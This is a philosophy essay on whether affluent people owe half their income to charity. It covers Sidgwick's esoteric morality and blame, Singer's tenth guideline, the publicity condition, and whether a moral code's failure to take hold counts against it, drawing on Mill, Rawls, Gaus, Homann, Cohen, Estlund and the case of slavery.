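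Deciding whether to blame someone is separate from deciding whether he acted wrongly. Anna's colleague Ben gives 5 percent of his income, which is more than anyone else she knows gives. Sidgwick held that it is always wrong for a person knowingly to do less good than he could, so by that standard Ben acts wrongly. Anna does too, if she could do more good by giving 60 percent. But Sidgwick also thought it useful to compare other people with an average standard and praise whatever exceeds it, because they need encouragement as well as blame. In a society where most people give nothing, Anna should therefore praise Ben warmly.

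Condemning everyone who gives nothing is riskier. Sidgwick expected it to annoy people and provoke a reaction that would undo some of the good done by the reformer's example. He advised the reformer to consider how much support she is likely to find. If ten people in Anna's office share her view, their disapproval might persuade others to give. If no one does, her colleagues will probably stop inviting her to things and give no more than before.

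Separating wrongness from blame can have strange results. Sidgwick allowed that it may be best for one person to do an act and for others to blame her for it. His example was rebellion, which is occasionally necessary, but people would rebel for poor reasons if nobody condemned and punished rebels. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, points out that a standard act-consequentialist must also judge guilt and punishment by their results.

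Nilekani (2022), in *Second order consequentialism*, would avoid some of these results by judging whole practices of blaming instead of single instances. Nilekani argues that people should adopt the standards of blame that would have the best consequences in the long run. On this view, people deserve blame for failing to join the right kind of group effort, but not simply because their own contributions are less than perfect. Anna might then blame neighbours who refuse to support an effective aid tax more than those who support it but give little themselves. But no such practice exists where she lives, so she would still have to decide whether to start one on her own.

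Murphy's followers and Kantians may think that blame should depend on what people deserve. In the example of 100 people, Ben gives only half of his fair share, and others do worse by giving nothing. But they may deserve less blame than people who ignore a rule they were brought up with.

### Asking for a tenth while believing in half

If Anna campaigns for a tenth, she has to decide what to say about the other 40 percent. This problem would not arise if she shared Murphy's view, since she could then think a tenth was exactly what each person owed. An act-consequentialist will be tempted to say that a tenth is enough.

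Singer has faced this accusation himself. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan suspects that Singer began to recommend giving about 10 percent of income because people are put off when they hear what utilitarianism really requires. When Walker put a similar point to him, Singer agreed that promoting a 10 percent standard is an example of "esoteric morality" if it raises more money than a stricter one would. But he said that if anyone asked why they should not give 20 or 40 percent, he would tell them that giving more would be better. He also said he had not endorsed the 10 percent guideline in recent years.

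The idea of an esoteric morality comes from Sidgwick's discussion of exceptions to rules. A man might think it right to lie when someone asks how he voted in a secret ballot. If he is correct, it is right for everyone in that position, and he can openly defend the exception as an improvement to the rule. But some acts are right, if at all, only because few people do them. Sidgwick mentioned celibacy, which would be a disaster if everyone chose it but is harmless because most people want to marry. They would still want to even if everyone agreed that celibacy is permissible. But people's reluctance to lie depends on their thinking it wrong, and it would fade if they agreed that anyone may lie as long as most others tell the truth. A person who relies on such an exception therefore has a reason to hide it.

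Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. He also concluded that it may be right to teach one group of people what it would be wrong to teach another. He called these conclusions paradoxical, and thought the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He expected genuine cases to be rare. Disapproval cannot restrain conduct that nobody discovers, and people who conceal what they do damage their own habits of honesty. He thought the problem would disappear in a community made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians.

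Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. As Singer explained the charge to Walker, officials teach the people they rule simple rules, and quietly break those rules whenever they judge that best. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). Singer told Walker that they reject the colonial assumption that one nation is wiser than another and may rule it, but do not think esoteric morality depends on that assumption. A nurse might let a man stay past visiting hours with his dying mother without thinking herself superior to anyone. She would do some good, which would be lost if every other family heard about it.

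Unlike the governor, Anna holds herself to a stricter rule than the one she teaches, and she gains nothing from the arrangement. But she would still be deciding which moral truths other people can cope with, and that part of Williams's complaint does not depend on who gains.

How far the complaint applies depends on what she actually says.

| What Anna might say | Does she believe it? |
|---|---|
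| "Please give a tenth." | It is a request, so it is neither true nor false |
| "A tenth would do a lot of good." | Yes |
| "I won't blame you if you stop at a tenth." | Yes, if she accepts Sidgwick's view of blame |
| "A tenth is all that you owe." | No |

Only the last is a lie. A doctor who thinks a patient should exercise for an hour a day may ask him to start with ten minutes, and she deceives him only if she says or implies that more would do him no good. It is harder to tell whether Anna is deceiving anyone, because someone who hears her ask for a tenth may assume she thinks a tenth is enough. If she intends that, she is misleading him, even though everything she has said is true. The clearest check is whether she would answer honestly if anyone asked.

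Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a theory esoteric if it implies that some people ought not to believe it or rely on it. By contrast, under an indirect theory such as Hare's, everyone may believe the theory, but they should not always reason from its basic principle. By Cholbi's definition, Singer's policy seems less esoteric than Singer suggests, because he wants most people to use a simple guideline but will explain the reasons to anyone interested. If Anna told people that they owed no more than a tenth, and hid the arguments for giving half, her morality would be fully esoteric.

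Candour might also reduce what Anna raises. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in an audience will give a tenth if she lets them think it is enough. If she adds that she thinks they owe half, six of them may give nothing. If her remark also inspires two of the other 50 to give 30 percent, she raises exactly as much as before. She would have to guess at these numbers.

The risk of discovery also counts against lying. Walker suggested that trust would fall if people knew that many people around them practised esoteric morality. Singer answered that if nearly everyone were a utilitarian, people could at least trust one another to do the most good, even if that sometimes meant missing an appointment. But Anna's listeners are not utilitarians, and if they learn that some campaigners understate what they believe, they will have less reason to trust what any campaigner tells them about duty. When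 Walker asked for a noble lie that had worked, Singer could not think of one offhand. This is only weak evidence against such lies because, as Walker said, the successful ones may never have been discovered.

### The publicity condition

Many philosophers think that a moral principle must still work when everyone knows it and the reasons for it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had people choose principles of justice knowing that the principles would be public. Hooker accepts a similar requirement for moral rules, and notes that Rawls traced the idea through Kurt Baier to Kant. The rules must be suitable for people to know widely, teach to children and use to justify their conduct to one another. A rule that worked only while people misunderstood it, as trial by ordeal did, would fail this requirement.

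The last requirement explains much of the condition's appeal. If Anna thinks Ben acts wrongly by giving 5 percent, she should be able to show him the principle he has broken. If the principle would do harm once he knew it, she can't justify her judgment to him.

Cholbi sets out how a consequentialist can answer critics of secret morality. Some say it is not a morality, but this settles a moral question by definition. Publishing a principle is an act, and a consequentialist will judge it by its results like any other. Others say secrecy involves deception or manipulation. The consequentialist can agree that these are usually wrong but deny that they always are. Holding Ben to a standard that Anna has hidden from him might seem unfair, but she does not have to blame him for failing to meet it.

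Cholbi thinks these replies succeed, but offers a different objection. A moral theory implies that certain benefits and burdens are justified, and the people who bear a burden usually know best how heavy it is. Nobody can fully learn from description what it is like to become a parent or lose a home. Someone who decides privately what other people must bear therefore lacks evidence that only those people can provide. They can be wrong, as Ebenezer Scrooge was when he found ordinary moral demands excessive, but their testimony deserves trust until there is a reason to doubt it. Cholbi concludes that the whole of a moral theory must be open to public scrutiny.

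The objection has some force against Anna. If she hides her belief that people are obliged to give half because she assumes they could not bear it, she may be wrong, and her silence makes it harder to find out. But she could ask people what giving half would be like for them, or talk to the few who have tried it, without saying that anyone is obliged to. Cholbi's argument shows that she needs to consult others about the burdens, but it is less clear that she must also tell them her whole theory.

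She can ask for a tenth without violating the publicity condition if she says openly that she thinks people owe more but expects a higher figure to raise less. Miklós and Tanyi similarly argue that institutions can have public procedures for reviewing their rules, so that no secret elite has to revise them. A campaign could publish its figure, its reasons and the date when it will reconsider. Singer has done part of this in *The Life You Can Save*, which suggests that people on fairly low incomes give much less than 10 percent and that those who earn the most give a third. He told Walker that very wealthy people should give more than a third.

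## Whether failure to take hold counts against a moral view

Suppose Anna tells her colleague Ben that she thinks affluent people should give away half their income. Ben replies that hardly anyone will ever live by such a rule, so it cannot be what morality requires. Anna could answer that his objection shows only that the rule will be hard to promote, and that people may still be obliged to follow it.

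### The argument from non-adoption

Ben's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Morality must guide what people do.
2. People will not follow a code that requires them to give half.
3. So that code is not the true morality.

The conclusion follows only if a code that people will not follow cannot guide them. But it can guide them in the sense that a doctor guides a patient by advising him to stop smoking, even if the patient goes on smoking. If "guide" means changing what people do, the conclusion follows more easily, but the first premise becomes hard to believe, since people break every moral code to some extent. And even if everyone else ignores the rule, Anna can follow it, so it can guide her.

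Ben has shown only that people will not give half, not that they cannot. He therefore cannot rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) illustrates the difference by remarking that he is not going to dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he easily could. Likewise, most affluent people who ignore charity appeals have the money and know how to send it.

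Repeated failure can be evidence of inability. If thousands of people sincerely tried to give half and they all gave up, Ben would have a better case. But few people have tried, and some of them do give half.

### Mill on wrongness and punishment

Some philosophers tie morality so closely to enforcement that a moral view's failure to take hold might count against it even when people are able to comply. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that calling an act wrong implies that the person ought to be punished for it in some way, whether by the law, by other people's opinion or by his own conscience. Mill thought this distinguishes duty, which we may exact from someone as we exact a debt, from conduct that we would merely like or admire. Giving half could therefore be admirable without being a duty.

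Mill's definition concerns the punishment people ought to suffer, whether or not they actually suffer it. So if Anna's neighbours ought to feel guilty about giving nothing, they act wrongly even if they feel no guilt. Whether non-adoption matters then depends on why they ought to feel guilty. If it is because they deserve to, non-adoption is irrelevant, since people can deserve blame that nobody will ever deliver. But non-adoption can matter a great deal if they ought to feel guilty because guilt would do some good.

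Suppose that guilt, blame and fines all do too much harm to be worth using in the bonfire town. A resident who lights a fire worth 2 to him, and does 6 worth of harm to his neighbours, would then do nothing wrong, simply because no way of punishing him is worthwhile. His neighbours could reasonably disagree. Mill accepted that the law should leave some wrongs alone because enforcement would do more harm than good, but he expected opinion and conscience to take over in those cases. His definition includes no further sanction for cases where these also do too much harm.

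### Rawls and Gaus on rules that people can support

Rawls made people's ability to live by a conception of justice part of the case for it. In *A Theory of Justice*, people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They have to choose in good faith, so they must not agree to principles they might be unable to honour once they learn their places. Rawls called this problem the strains of commitment and used it against utilitarianism, under which people at the bottom of society might have to accept poor lives because others gain more. He also required a conception of justice to be stable, meaning that people who grow up under it should acquire a sense of justice strong enough to sustain it.

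A poll of today's adults would settle neither matter. If children raised in a generous society willingly went on giving half, the code could be stable even if it is unpopular now. The strains of commitment might even favour a demanding code. Someone who does not know whether she will be affluent or destitute has to ask whether she could bear to give half if affluent, and whether she could accept a code that let affluent people keep nine tenths if destitute. Rawls designed the method for the basic institutions of a single society, so applying it to a moral code goes beyond his own use of it.

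Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, objects that Rawls lets people's faults shape the content of justice. Suppose it were human nature for talented people to resent anyone less talented who was as well off as they were, and to stop cooperating in response. The people choosing principles would have to give the talented more, and on Rawls's theory the result would be perfectly just. Estlund agrees that a society might have good reason to accommodate the resentment, but he does not see why it should change what justice is. The objection is strong if Rawls's choosers take account of every fact about human motivation, though Estlund notes that Rawls's later work may let them consider only people's fundamental interests.

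Gaus, who argued against Hardin that cooperation needs internalised rules, also had a theory of when such rules have authority. If Anna blames Ben for giving too little, she claims the standing to tell him what to do. Gaus thought that free and equal people have this standing only under rules that each of them has sufficient reason to endorse, judged by that person's own values. Each compares a proposed rule with having no rule on the matter. Here is an invented example in which Carla, another colleague, joins them:

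| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Give half | Give a fifth | Give a tenth | No rule |
| Ben | Give a tenth | Give a fifth | No rule | Give half |
| Carla | Give a fifth | Give a tenth | No rule | Give half |

All three have reason to prefer a rule of a tenth or a fifth to no rule, so either could have authority over them, but a rule of half could not. Gaus thought that when several rules pass this test, the one the society has settled on is binding. So if a society hasn't adopted a rule, that counts against the rule's authority here, but only in a limited way. The rankings represent what people have reason to prefer after adequate reflection, and Ben could be wrong about his own. The theory also concerns what people may demand of one another, so Anna could still have excellent reasons to give half herself.

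### Order ethics

The most direct defence of Ben's conclusion comes from order ethics, a German approach that looks for morality mainly in the rules of the economy and the state. Karl Homann, in *Ökonomik*, argues that philosophers since Kant have concentrated on justifying norms and neglected how to implement them. Constant scrutiny by neighbours kept people to the rules in small traditional communities, but people in modern societies can easily move away from it. Homann thinks conscience is a poor substitute because competitors can exploit anyone who behaves better than the rules require. A factory that pays for a filter when its rivals do not may lose its customers while the river stays dirty.

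Homann concludes that a moral rule is valid only if people could implement it in an incentive-compatible way. He presents this as a modern reading of "ought implies can", which adds an economic limit to the physical and psychological ones. His test is whether people could sustain the rule under suitable incentives, so he denies that whatever they happen to do is right. The test is still demanding, because Homann warns against appealing to moral preferences too soon to explain why people comply. He wants rules from which everyone gains, and he treats apparent sacrifices as investments. On his reading, people should honour their parents because they will one day need their own children's help. Affluent people can expect no such return from giving half their income to strangers abroad.

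A factory owner who would lose money on a filter can still install one, so economic pressure doesn't make him unable to do so in the ordinary sense. Homann's better argument is that a rule for solving a shared problem binds people only if they can rely on others to keep it. This is plausible for the filter, which may achieve nothing if no one else installs one, but much less plausible for Anna's gift, which helps someone whether or not Ben gives too.

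Davies, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *A Contractarian View on Homann's Ethical Approach*, a working paper from the University of Freiburg, object that Homann assumes moral rules can be incentive-compatible without showing how. They add that people who accepted a rule in advance may want to renegotiate it if it leaves them very poor, and suggest a basic income to prevent this. They also designed a laboratory experiment in which anonymous pairs play ten rounds under each of four conditions, choosing each time whether to cooperate. In the first condition, the choices have neutral names, and in the second, the experimenters describe cooperation as moral. In the third, a player can give up 3 points to take 12 from her partner, and in the fourth, the two can agree to share part of the gains from not cooperating. The table gives one player's points in a single round.

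| Condition | Both cooperate | Only her partner does | Only she does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or moral description | 30 | 50 | 6 | 20 |
| Her partner penalises her whenever she does not cooperate | 30 | 38 | 6 | 8 |
| Agreed sharing | 30 | 38 | 18 | 20 |

In every row, she earns more in that round by not cooperating, whatever her partner does. The design therefore tests whether weak incentives help, but not how people behave once the incentives fully support cooperation. The team planned to run the experiment in the summer of 2022. The abstract of the journal version, by Kuang, Franke and colleagues (2023), still mentions only a design, so the study offers no evidence for or against Homann. Results could show whether people follow a rule under certain incentives, but not whether the rule is morally valid.

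In *The Economics of Morality and The Fabric of Social Sciences* (*ORDO*, 2025), Minnameier works out how moral rules can be incentive-compatible. Suppose two people want something worth 20, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth 40. If both are equally strong and both fight, each loses 10 on average. Without a rule, in the symmetrical equilibrium, each fights half the time and gains 5 on average. Now suppose they learn a rule that whoever arrives first may fight for it and the other should give way. If both follow the rule and each is equally likely to arrive first, each gains 10 on average. Someone who always fought, or always gave way, against a person who followed the rule would average only 5.

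Such rules need people who are ready to defend them. Minnameier writes that someone who has learned always to be kind, and gives way even when she arrives first, invites others to take everything. People can defend the rules with sanctions that aren't material, such as those involving affection, respect or reputation. But he doesn't conclude that economics can replace ethics, because he treats whether people can sustain a rule as a question about its effectiveness. He argues that judging whether the rule is just is a separate matter and requires an impartial view.

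### Cohen on principles and rules of regulation

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar distinction in his criticism of Rawls, between rules of regulation, which people adopt for their effects, and fundamental principles, by which people judge those effects. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) quotes him describing fundamental principles as "statements of our more ultimate and fact-free convictions".

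His reasoning applies to Anna's campaign. She might support a rule of giving a tenth because a stricter rule would raise less. That fact supports the rule only if she also accepts some principle, such as that people should relieve as much poverty as they can. If a rule of giving a fifth began to raise more, she should change the rule and keep the principle. She might defend the principle with another fact, such as that poverty makes people suffer, but then she would need a further principle about suffering. Cohen thought that this regress must end in a principle that rests on no facts. On his view, the failure of a code is a reason to choose another rule of regulation, but not to change the fundamental principle.

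Cohen's distinction does not fully answer Ben's claim, which is about what people have a duty to do. Wiens (2015) observes in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice* that Cohen's fundamental principles concern what we should think, even where this makes no practical difference to what we should do. Few people have held that something can be good only if we can achieve it. Someone could accept Cohen's whole argument and still agree with Ben about duty.

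### Estlund on unwillingness

Estlund grants that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do, and counts a person as able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he is so selfish that he cannot bring himself to take it to the tip. Bill has no phobia or compulsion. Estlund thinks it would be silly to conclude that Bill has no duty to stop.

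The philosopher James Griffin held that moral norms have to fit human agents, so they cannot require anything beyond natural human motivation. Estlund replies by imagining a queue of people behind Bill, all offering the same excuse, that they are selfish. If selfishness does not release Bill from his duty, it does not release Nina, who is next, or Kim behind her. Their excuse would be no better if every human being were in the queue. If a trait became an excuse because everyone shared it, then nobody would have a duty to be less cruel if all people were cruel by nature.

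The queue example leaves out what widespread failure can indicate about a task. If only Bill fails, the natural explanation is a fault in Bill, but if everyone fails, including people who are otherwise kind and conscientious, the task may be harder than it looks. Estlund can accept this, since he allows that a requirement may be unreasonably demanding. He thinks parents are entitled to refuse to hand over their babies to the state, as Plato's ideal city would require, if their attachment to their children is morally reasonable. It is not enough that the attachment is common. On this view, Ben should argue that giving half is too great a sacrifice to require, and a prediction that people will refuse is at best weak evidence for that.

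A failure to do one's duty can also be excusable. Estlund imagines someone who could save lives by crossing a glass bridge high over a canyon but is too frightened to step onto it. She may deserve little blame, though she still ought to cross. Fear would not excuse her if she could bring herself to cross for people of her own race but not for others. Many affluent people may have some excuse for giving little, such as never having met anyone who gives more, but they need an excuse only if they ought to have given more.

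Wiens objects that, on the most plausible reading of Estlund's definition of ability, someone who makes an honest effort to overcome her reluctance and still fails is unable to act, so the requirement no longer applies to her. Estlund responds to this objection in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). The objection would release from the requirement people who have seriously tried to give half, but not Bill, who has not tried, or most of Anna's neighbours.

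Estlund thinks that justice may ignore the limits of people's motivation but not the limits of their intelligence, and *Which Limitations Block Requirements?* argues that he has no principled way to treat the two differently. A code that required everyone to calculate the effects of every purchase would be absurd because nobody could do it. But weakness of will and lack of understanding are often hard to separate, as when someone gives nothing because distant suffering never seems quite real to her, so the contrast with Bill is less clear than it seems.

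Estlund also explains why a true moral view can be a bad plan. A professor has a duty to accept an invitation to review a book and to write the review. But if he accepts, he will put off writing it forever. Perhaps he ought to decline so that the journal can ask someone else, even though he still ought to have accepted and written the review. Similarly, a society might have a duty to adopt a strict code and follow it, but have good reason not to adopt the code if its members will not follow it. Estlund therefore distinguishes principles from proposals. Ben's prediction can defeat a proposal to teach the code without counting against the principle.

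### Slavery as a test case

For centuries, the free people who ran slaveholding societies mostly regarded slavery as normal. Someone in 1700 could have used Ben's argument against an early abolitionist, saying that morality must guide action and people will not give up slavery, so slavery is not wrong. If that argument were sound, abolitionists would have been mistaken until they began to win. Few people today would accept that, which is a strong objection to the idea that a moral view is refuted simply because people don't adopt it.

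Claims about what the majority feels depend on who is counted. The 1860 census recorded about 402,000 enslaved people among South Carolina's 704,000 inhabitants, so most people in the state had every reason to oppose slavery. When people say that majority feeling protected slavery, they usually mean the feeling of those who could vote or serve on juries. A claim that "people" will not adopt a code can likewise leave out those whom it would protect, such as the people who would receive Anna's money under a rule of half.

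Most of the theories that tie morality to acceptance can condemn slavery. Gaus's theory does so because enslaved people had no reason to endorse rules that made them property, so no slaveholder had the authority to demand obedience. But under Gaus's theory, a rule against slavery has authority over a slaveholder only if his own values give him reason to endorse it, and it is less clear that every slaveholder had such a reason. Rawls's choosers would reject slavery because any of them might turn out to be enslaved.

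Slavery is a harder case for order ethics. It fails Homann's requirement that everyone should gain, but so does abolition, at least when slaveholders get nothing in return. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament voted £20 million to compensate the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The law might not have passed otherwise. But it would be strange if slaveholding became wrong only when somebody found an affordable way to end it. Homann could reply that abolition was implementable all along, as later events proved. But then nobody in 1700 could have inferred from the failure of abolitionism that its central claim was false, and Ben cannot draw the same inference about giving half.

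Minnameier's property rule lets the first person to take possession of something keep it. If two planters claim the same person, the rule saves them a fight, and each does best to follow it. The rule is incentive-compatible for all the players because the game treats the enslaved person as the prize and not as a player. *Karl Homann, Seen from the Perspective of Coherentist Business Ethics* (2023) argues that analysing economic problems as social dilemmas is only one coherent approach, so Homann's theory cannot claim to be universal. Slavery supports that criticism, since its main problem was domination, not a failure of masters and slaves to coordinate on something better for both.

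The test shows that a true moral claim can fail to win people over, but it doesn't support any particular unpopular claim, since cranks and tyrants have also proposed codes that nobody wanted. A rule against slavery also differs from Anna's rule, because it forbids people to do a terrible thing to others, while hers requires them to give up money they may have earned honestly. Someone could therefore think that slavery was always wrong and that giving half is optional. But that conclusion would have to rest on the difference between harming people and failing to help them, or on the size of the sacrifice, and not on how many people will comply.

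### Two questions and what remains in dispute

The two sides may be answering different questions, one about which acts people should punish with guilt, blame or law, and the other about what a person has reason to do. A rule's failure to take hold bears directly on the first question, because trying to teach guilt that people never come to feel wastes effort and may do harm. It bears on the second mainly by changing what a person's acts will achieve, as when a filter is useless unless other factories install one too. If Anna and Ben accept this proposal, they can agree both that nobody should blame people who stop at giving a tenth and that affluent people have strong reasons to give half.

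They may still disagree about whether those reasons amount to a duty. For followers of Mill or Gaus, a duty is something others may in principle demand. If nobody may properly demand half of Ben's income, he does no wrong by keeping it, however much good it would do elsewhere. By Sidgwick's stricter standard, he does wrong whether or not blaming him would help. This dispute is partly about the word "wrong", but it affects how Ben should regard his own conduct. If he failed in a duty, he has something to regret and perhaps to make up for, whereas if he only had good reasons to give, he merely passed up a chance to do something fine.

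Estlund's view also faces a puzzle, which he illustrates with two doctors, Slice and Patch. Their patient will die unless one operates and the other stitches the wound, and an operation without stitches would make the death agonising. Each goes golfing, and would have gone whatever the other did. Slice should not cut if nobody will stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch if Slice doesn't cut, yet the patient seems to have been wronged. Estlund suggests that some moral requirements apply to a combination of acts without being any one person's obligation. A society could be required in this way to follow a code that does good only if most people follow it. Ben may object that a requirement can't guide anyone if it falls on nobody in particular. Estlund answers that understanding justice has value even without practical use, because a person who cares about justice needs to know what it is.

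The proposal also assumes that people can have moral reasons that do not depend on which rules they could agree to. Homann rejects this because he holds that in modern societies no norms exist prior to those people establish. Constructivists, who think moral principles result from a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement, may reject it too. *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism* argues that Cohen's thesis about the structure of principles does not refute constructivism, because constructivists are asking how anyone could justify a principle without assuming that objective moral facts exist. If constructivists are right, facts about what people could accept help determine what is right, as well as which rules to teach. But that would still not make Ben's argument sound, because the failure of Anna's campaign would show only what people had refused, possibly for bad reasons.
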